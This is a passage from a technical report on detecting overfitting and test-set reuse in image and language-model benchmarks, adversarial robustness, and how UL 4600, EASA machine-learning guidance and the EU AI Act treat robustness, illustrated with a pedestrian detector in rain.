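As a check, the researchers applied the method to the 1,271,167 images used to train the VGG16 classifier. It rejected the hypothesis that the model was independent of the images with 99.9994 per cent confidence, as it should for training data. A search that chose the nearest error instead of the most confident one detected no dependence, and neither did two kinds of random shift.

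On ImageNet's test images, the method found no overfitting. The p-value, an upper limit on the probability of a gap this large if the model and the test set were independent, was 0.96 for VGG16. The researchers also trained 120 copies of ResNet-50 and averaged the results to test whether the design and training procedure, rather than a single trained model, fit the test set too closely. The p-value for this test was 1.

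The researchers acknowledge that either there was no overfitting or the method was too weak to detect it. They had some evidence for the second explanation, because the method also did not detect overfitting to the training images when they used a sample about as large as the test set.

The formula for the smallest detectable gap shows why the size of the sample matters:

smallest detectable gap = √(2σ² ln(3/δ) / m) + 4.5 ln(3/δ) / m

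Here m is the number of images, δ is the chosen p-value and σ is the standard deviation of the differences in the last column of the table. With δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.3, an invented but plausible value, the gap must exceed 0.42 percentage points for 50,000 test images but only 0.08 points for the full training set. The actual overfitting may be larger than the gap. In the eight-image example, the test error was 25 points too low, but the gap was 19 points.

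The threshold is also conservative. With an exact test, p-values for independent models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in the artificial experiment nearly all of them were close to 1. The method therefore gives few false alarms but misses small effects. Its null result is some evidence against severe overfitting to ImageNet's test set, but does not rule out a modest amount.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

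In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet by repeating the original procedures for collecting and labelling images. They then used these sets to test models from about a decade of research.

| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
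| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the drop does not look like overfitting to the old test sets. The newest models had been through the most rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new images, and the gains were larger. Between AlexNet and the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

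Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder than the original ones. They had asked at least ten online workers to pick out the images that belonged to each class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new test set than on the original set, but 2.1 points higher on another new set built from the images that workers chose most often.

This shows that the choice of images has a large effect, but it does not fully explain the drop. Workers chose images in the main new set 73 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than the original images (71 per cent). Chance may explain part of the drop, because with so few workers per image, some ambiguous images will get a high score by luck, and a set selected by score will contain too many of them. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy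 by a similar amount.

One of the CIFAR-10 models, which Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, lost about as much accuracy as an ordinary model with the same original score, so its robustness to small worst-case changes did not protect it against slightly harder photographs.

Other evidence suggests that test-set reuse does less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle competitions, which found little severe overfitting even though teams could repeatedly check their scores on a public leaderboard. One reason may be that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes. If all 1,000 models in the earlier example made identical errors, choosing the best would gain nothing. Another reason, described in *What Fits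 (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), is that a large number of classes makes the test scores harder to exploit.

These findings come from popular public benchmarks, so a company with a few hundred test images and an automated search for better models has less reason for confidence. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a safeguard for AI agents that repeatedly test changes on one benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted, and the statistical test allows for every possible sequence of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible sequences. Allowing for all of them widens the margin of error on 10,000 test items from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, using a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

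### Reworded questions for language models

Language models learn from so much text that developers often cannot tell whether it contained a particular test question. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, look for signs of overfitting with a detector called "Chameleon". It uses one language model to rephrase a benchmark's questions, but not the answer options, and then compares another model's answers to the old and new versions.

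The comparison uses McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two results differ. If a model gets b questions right only in the original wording and c right only in the new wording, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With b = 800 and c = 490, for example, the statistic is 74.5.

The researchers tested 32 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In the main comparison, 22 of 27 openly available models and all five OpenAI models did significantly worse on the reworded questions. GPT-4o fell from 83.9 to 81.5 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 90.6 to 88.4 per cent. The 27 open models lost 2.15 per cent of their correct answers on average. The 2.75 per cent reported in the paper's abstract is the average for models with a significant loss.

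The results show that wording affects the score, but they do not establish overfitting to MMLU, because the method has no equivalent of importance weights. The reworded questions may simply be less natural or harder to understand. A useful control would be to write new questions, reword them in the same way and compare the drops in score. If the score fell as much on questions the model could never have seen, memorised test items could not be the cause.

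Small errors in the rewording also matter when the effect is only about two points. Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked the questions automatically, found problems in 1 to 2 per cent and corrected them. Yet one of their published examples wrongly changes division by "the reciprocal of the larger integer" into division by the integer itself.

They also found that more accurate models tended to lose more accuracy, and suggest that these models rely more heavily on familiar phrasing. Part of this trend arises simply because models that score close to chance have little accuracy to lose. The smallest Llama model, for example, scored 28 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent.

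### Adversarial examples without overfitting

A model can have adversarial examples without having memorised its training data. The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs described earlier, for example, had them even though it had no training data to overfit.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer another explanation. Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the correct class, including faint patterns that people do not notice. For a task with two classes, let y be +1 or −1 and let f(x) be the value of a feature, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

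average of y × f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each image:

average of [ min y × f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] > 0

Suppose a feature measures a faint texture, and its value is 0.1 in pictures of horses and −0.1 in pictures of trucks. The feature identifies the class perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can give a picture of a horse the value found in pictures of trucks. A model that uses this feature will be accurate on new photographs and still have adversarial examples.

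To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the new label. An altered image of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test |
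|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed for each original class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. If the alterations had only exploited accidents in the first network's training data, the second network could not have learned anything from them that worked on new images. The last row is particularly convincing because all the altered dogs in that experiment had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible shape would have misclassified real dogs. The predictive information must have come from the small alterations.

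The experiment shows only that some adversarial examples use real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between models and could not be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. A developer can look for them by training the same network several times, since an error that appears in only one copy is more likely to be a bug than one that appears in every copy.

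### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training can itself cause overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the error rate under attack throughout training. The error rate on the test images reached a minimum and then rose, even though the error rate on the training images kept falling.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest test error under attack | Test error under attack at the end |
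|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Developers can usually continue ordinary training for as long as possible without such harm. Larger networks did better under attack but did not avoid the rise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is milder when the permitted change is limited to 2/255 than at larger limits.

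The best remedy that Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. This can mean reusing the test set, because the lowest error in each row of the table is known only from the test images. They therefore set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Its test error under attack was 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent when they used the test set to choose the stopping point. Reusing the test set lowered the error by only 0.2 points in this case, while stopping early lowered it by much more.

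Early stopping also accounted for the apparent advance made by a training method called TRADES. Its reported error under attack was 43.4 per cent, using a network saved before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, the error rose to 50.6 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack, had an error of 42.3 per cent.

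*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central problem that early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve. Training with a single-step attack can fail more suddenly. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), accuracy under stronger attacks can drop from its peak to almost zero.

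The sign of overfitting was the growing difference between results on training and test images. Adversarial examples alone would not have revealed it, since even the best CIFAR-10 network in the table failed on 43.2 per cent of the attacked test images.

### What a failed perturbation test means

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails when a tester shifts the image by a few pixels. If the pedestrian is still clearly visible, this proves that the detector fails on at least one input. To find out whether overfitting is responsible, an engineer can apply the same procedure to training images, test images and new images from the same source, and compare the failure rates. The next table uses invented rates.

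| Training images | Test images | New images | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The detector relies on fragile features | Change the training data or method |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | Overfitting to the training set | Collect more training data or stop training earlier |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | Contamination or heavy reuse of the test set, or harder new images | Look for copied images and replace the test set |

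With 2,000 independent images in each group, the margin of error on a rate of 20 per cent is about 1.8 points, so chance would not explain differences this large. Passing the perturbation test would not rule out overfitting, because a detector can be stable under small shifts and still have learned the streets in its test set.

In the last row, the new images may be harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues faced the same doubt because they had to reconstruct a collection process years later. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by collecting all its images at the start, dividing them at random by journey so that near-identical frames stay together, and leaving one part unused until it has chosen the final model.

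## What UL 4600, aviation guidance and the EU AI Act ask for

A manufacturer with good test results still has to show that it ran the right tests and that the results are good enough. Three documents influence what it must show. UL 4600 is a US standard for judging the safety case of a self-driving vehicle, meaning the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aviation and is turning it into rules. The EU AI Act is a 2024 law that covers AI systems in most industries. The three documents put the same problems under different headings:

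| Problem | UL 4600 | EASA guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Inaccurate sensor data | Stability | Robustness |
| Fog, snow or rain | Limits of the operational design domain | Robustness | Robustness |
| Failed sensor | Defects and incorrect sensor data | System safety assessment | Robustness |
| Deliberately altered scene | Malicious physical acts | Robustness and information security | Cybersecurity |
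| Gaps in the training data | Incomplete or biased data | Data management | Data governance |

The headings have practical effects, because they often decide which team runs a test and what counts as passing it.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is a voluntary industry standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition (UL, 2023) excludes from its scope the question of whether a ten-second warning gives a driver enough time to take over. It therefore does not settle the main issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, whether an alert reaches the driver in time.

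UL 4600 lists "prompt elements", which are hazards and conditions that the developer has to consider, whereas a conventional test standard might require a car to detect a dummy at 30 metres. For each element, the developer must argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but must then argue that excluding it is safe. In UL's example, a car that never sets out in snow may still meet unforecast snow during a trip. The developer therefore has to argue that the car can stop in its lane, and show that such stops will be rare enough for the added risk to be acceptable.

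The scope of UL 4600 includes sensor data that may be "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or misleading". These terms cover most of the perturbations in the earlier cases. Noise makes a reading inaccurate, a frozen frame is incorrect, a lost channel leaves the data incomplete, and false lidar returns are misleading. The standard also covers flaws in simulation models and in training and test data. A developer should therefore consider whether the training images lack conditions that occur on the road, and whether reusing a test set has inflated the measured performance.

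UL 4600 covers only some deliberate perturbations in detail. Its scope includes physical attacks, such as damaging a sensor and presumably putting a sticker on a road sign. For information security, it requires a security plan and lists concerns specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves the details to other standards.

Developers can also use evidence from two established car standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera blinded by low sun. A UL 4600 safety case has to cover both kinds of problem.

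This flexibility makes a claim of conformity hard for outsiders to interpret. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer. The developer does not have to publish the safety case. The public could therefore learn that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without learning how often it fails to detect a pedestrian. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add to the lists.

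*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, separates the causes of a bad input more explicitly, with one objective for failures of the subsystems that supply a model's inputs, another for operational inputs unlike the training inputs, and a third for adversarial action. A further objective requires the rest of the system to tolerate wrong outputs from the model. Separating the causes is useful for faults such as a frozen image. A check for unfamiliar inputs would accept the image because it looks like ordinary training data, but a developer working through the objective on failed subsystems should think of this fault.

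SCSC compared its objectives with a UL 4600 draft from October 2019 and found no significant omissions. The comparison matched objectives only to the draft's section headings, so it is weak evidence that the two documents require the same work. SCSC acknowledges that meeting one document's requirements does not guarantee meeting the other's, and that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

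### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

Conventional aviation software is certified partly by tracing each piece of source code to a requirement. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards, this does not work for a neural network because no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement. EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model.

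EASA set out these objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024), which covers systems that assist people or work with them. It distinguishes stability from robustness. To verify stability, an applicant examines how the model responds to ordinary fluctuations in its inputs, such as sensor noise, across the operational design domain. To verify robustness, the applicant tests the model in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and on inputs unlike the training data. These tests should also include "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines broadly as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the model's behaviour.

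Another objective is a stable training process. Small changes to the training data, a few wrong labels or different random starting values should not produce a very different model. A developer can check this by training the model several times and comparing the results.

EASA suggests using optimisation tools to find adversarial inputs, then adding them to the training data. After retraining, the developer would need to search again and fully re-test the model, because retraining on one kind of failure can lower overall performance, as it did in one TaxiNet experiment.

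The applicant must also test the version of the model that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model. Developers often convert a trained model to simpler arithmetic so that it runs on a smaller computer. EASA's suggested robustness tests for the converted model include bad weather and unfamiliar inputs, but not adversarial cases. A separate objective requires evidence that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, but this covers adversarial robustness only if the applicant lists it as one of those properties. The rounding errors that undermined some robustness proofs are a good reason to list it.

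Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible, so the guidance calls for an evaluation that covers all pairs of operating parameters. Suppose there are ten parameters, such as rain, light and camera angle, each with four levels. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. But there are only 45 pairs of parameters, each with 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

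Tests chosen to cover pairs of conditions can miss failures that need three at once, such as heavy rain, dim light and a person in dark clothing. A particular combination of three levels has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in a random test. Thirty random tests would include it less than 40 per cent of the time, and thirty tests chosen to cover pairs would probably do only slightly better.

### The state of the aviation rules

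The concept paper is not binding. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-based systems. It is meant as a general foundation, and a second proposal would add rules for particular parts of aviation.

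Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. In June, EASA had released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and more highly automated systems. Applicants can use the guidance to prepare for approval, but the final requirements may differ.

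The main industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), but its June 2026 annual report still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's document list gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting report (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

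### Statistical, formal and empirical evidence

EASA's objectives let the applicant choose suitable methods. The ISO/IEC 24029 standards are more specific about methods for neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use the formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025.

MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA, examined the same kinds of method. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023) lists ISO/IEC 24029 among the documents whose definitions the project set out to align. The executive summary of *MLEAP Final Report* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024) notes that ISO and IEC use "robustness" for performance under both ordinary and adverse inputs, whereas EASA calls performance under ordinary inputs "stability". A supplier that reports "robustness" under the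 ISO definition may therefore have tested only sensor noise, which would not meet EASA's robustness objective.

The next table gives MLEAP's assessment of the methods.

| Method | How it works | Best suited to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on a sample of inputs | Stability, bias and unusual cases | A sample cannot cover an input space with many dimensions |
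| Formal | Proves a property for every input in a set | Stability, and which states a system can reach | Most proofs cover only small regions |
| Empirical | Uses field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement | Less critical applications | Gives less confidence in the result |

Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining the methods. For a camera system, this could mean measuring the miss rate on thousands of rainy images, proving stability around a few important ones and driving the vehicle in real rain. The proofs would cover only those few images, but could reveal a weakness that the sample missed. One of the three MLEAP partners, Numalis, sells software for formal analysis and has worked on the ISO/IEC robustness standards, so the favourable view of formal methods is not entirely independent, although the report openly describes their limits.

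MLEAP also casts doubt on another of EASA's objectives, which concerns overfitting. It asks applicants to verify a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model will perform on new data than on its training data. In MLEAP's tests, such bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The simplest bound helps to explain why. If training can select any of H possible models, using m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

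error on new data − error on training data ≤ √( [ln H + ln(1/δ)] / (2m) )

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln H is about 288,000. With 120 million independent training examples, the bound is about 3.5 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters, trained on a million images, the bound is 330 percentage points, which is valid but useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. More refined bounds take account of what the network has learned, but MLEAP could not draw firm conclusions from the ones it tried on deep networks. For a camera model, a separate test set that the developers have not used is therefore much better evidence.

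### Robustness and cybersecurity in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and lists possible remedies such as redundancy and fail-safe plans. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, including through adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

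The Act therefore classifies a perturbation by whether someone intended it. A stop sign hidden by mud is a robustness problem, while one altered with stickers is a cybersecurity problem, even if the model makes the same mistake. This distinction is useful for estimating risk but less useful for testing. If a company gives adversarial tests to its security team, the team might cancel them after deciding that nobody has access to the camera. The company would then lose a good way of finding errors that can also occur without an attacker.

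An expert group set up by the EU had earlier divided the problem differently. Its 2020 checklist for trustworthy AI, which SCSC compares with its own objectives, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". A developer can do the same under the Act by running one set of adversarial tests and using the results in both parts of its documentation.

The EU AI Act deals with overfitting through its rules on data, which require representative datasets and define validation data partly by their role in preventing it. Article 15 does not mention overfitting.

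The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. However, Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars and aircraft, because they already need approval under EU vehicle or aviation law. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing new technical rules.

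In aviation this has begun with NPA 2025-07, which EASA presents on its website as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15. General rules alone will not change what an aircraft maker must demonstrate, but EASA also plans to amend all related certification specifications as part of the wider rulemaking task.

Car makers will have to follow vehicle-approval rules, many of which come from a United Nations forum. A document from that forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the risks of AI in vehicles. It puts lack of robustness under model and training risks, distribution shift under data risks, and insufficient test coverage under verification risks. The document offers examples of good practice rather than limits that a car must meet.

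### A pedestrian detector in rain

"The system shall detect pedestrians in rain" is too vague to test. It gives no amount of rain, distance or permitted number of misses. The vehicle's stopping distance is a good place to start. If a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) = 26 metres

The following claim uses invented limits for the rain and the miss rate:

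In daylight and rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, the system detects a pedestrian in the car's path at a distance of at least 26 metres in 99.9 per cent of encounters, at 95 per cent confidence.

About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support this claim. With one miss, the test needs about 4,700 encounters, and with two, about 6,300. An encounter is one approach to one person, and the encounters should include different people, places and showers.

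Under UL 4600, this claim would be one part of a larger argument. The developer would also have to explain what happens when the rain exceeds 10 millimetres per hour. The car might measure the rain and stop in its lane, as in UL's snow example. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a day and meets unforecast heavy rain once every 2,000 hours. It will make five such stops a day, or about 1,800 a year. If one stop in 10,000 leads to a collision, the fleet will have a collision about every five and a half years. The safety case needs evidence for each of these figures and a reason why the result is acceptable. It also has to cover dirty lenses, failed cameras and types of pedestrian missing from the training data.

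For EASA's guidance, imagine the detector on a taxiing aircraft, where it warns the pilot about people ahead. The applicant would divide the requirement into several claims, again with invented limits:

- Stability: adding the camera's measured noise to images of people in rain changes the result for fewer than one person in 1,000.
- Robustness: in the heaviest permitted rain, with drops on the lens, the system detects at least 99 per cent of people at the required distance.
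- Unfamiliar inputs: in hail, which was absent from the training data, the system either meets the same limit or tells the pilot that it is unavailable.
- Implementation: the converted model meets all these limits on the aircraft's computer, with the real camera connected.

The applicant would also search for adversarial cases and document what it found. To cover all pairs of conditions, the tests would have to combine rain, for example, at least once with every light level, every camera angle and so on.

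Article 15 would apply to the car only through future vehicle rules, but its division into accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity leads to a different set of claims. The accuracy claim could be the one above. A robustness claim might be that if water blocks the main camera, the car switches to radar and slows down within one second. A cybersecurity claim might be that a specified search that used full knowledge of the model found no pattern that someone could print on a raincoat to reduce the detection rate below 95 per cent.

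The three sets of claims share much of their evidence, so a developer who records the amount of rain, the distance and the result of each encounter can use the same test drives for all three. But each document emphasises something that is easier to miss in the others. UL 4600 emphasises what happens outside the permitted conditions, EASA's guidance emphasises changes to the model after training, and the AI Act emphasises attackers.

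### The missing numerical thresholds

None of the three documents contains a number such as the 99.9 per cent in the example. UL 4600 does not cover how much risk is acceptable to society, EASA lets applicants propose their own tolerances, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Two companies could therefore claim to follow the same document even if one's detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and the other's misses one in 10,000. Companies also have a commercial interest in choosing limits that their products already meet.

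The usual reply is that the right threshold depends on how people use the system. MLEAP's own examples had very different targets, with a word error rate of 10 per cent for transcribing air traffic control and a detection rate of 95 per cent for damage to an aircraft's surface. Even for the pedestrian detector, the miss rate is only one factor in the number of collisions:

collisions per kilometre = pedestrians in the path per kilometre × probability of a miss × probability that a miss causes a collision

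If a car meets one pedestrian in its path every 1,000 kilometres, fails to detect one in 1,000 and hits one in ten of those it fails to detect, it will have one collision every 10 million kilometres. A shuttle in a pedestrian zone might meet someone in its path every kilometre. With the same detector and the same chance of hitting a pedestrian it fails to detect, it would have a collision every 10,000 kilometres. To match the car, it would need a miss rate of one in a million, which would take about 3 million encounters to demonstrate. Its developer would do better to add a second kind of sensor or make the shuttle slower.

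This is a strong argument against a single limit for all detectors, but it does not rule out limits on harm. Aviation already has them for whole systems. Under the rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers use this limit to calculate how reliable each part must be. A vehicle regulator could similarly set a maximum collision rate and let each manufacturer derive the miss rate for its own detector. The calculation would be less certain than for a mechanical part, because nobody knows exactly how often a car will meet each condition.

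A regulator can also require manufacturers to disclose performance figures without setting a limit. The AI Act goes furthest in this direction. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. If vehicle rules adopted this requirement and made the figures public, buyers and researchers could compare how well detectors work in rain, but only if the rules also specified the amount of rain, the distance and how to count misses.
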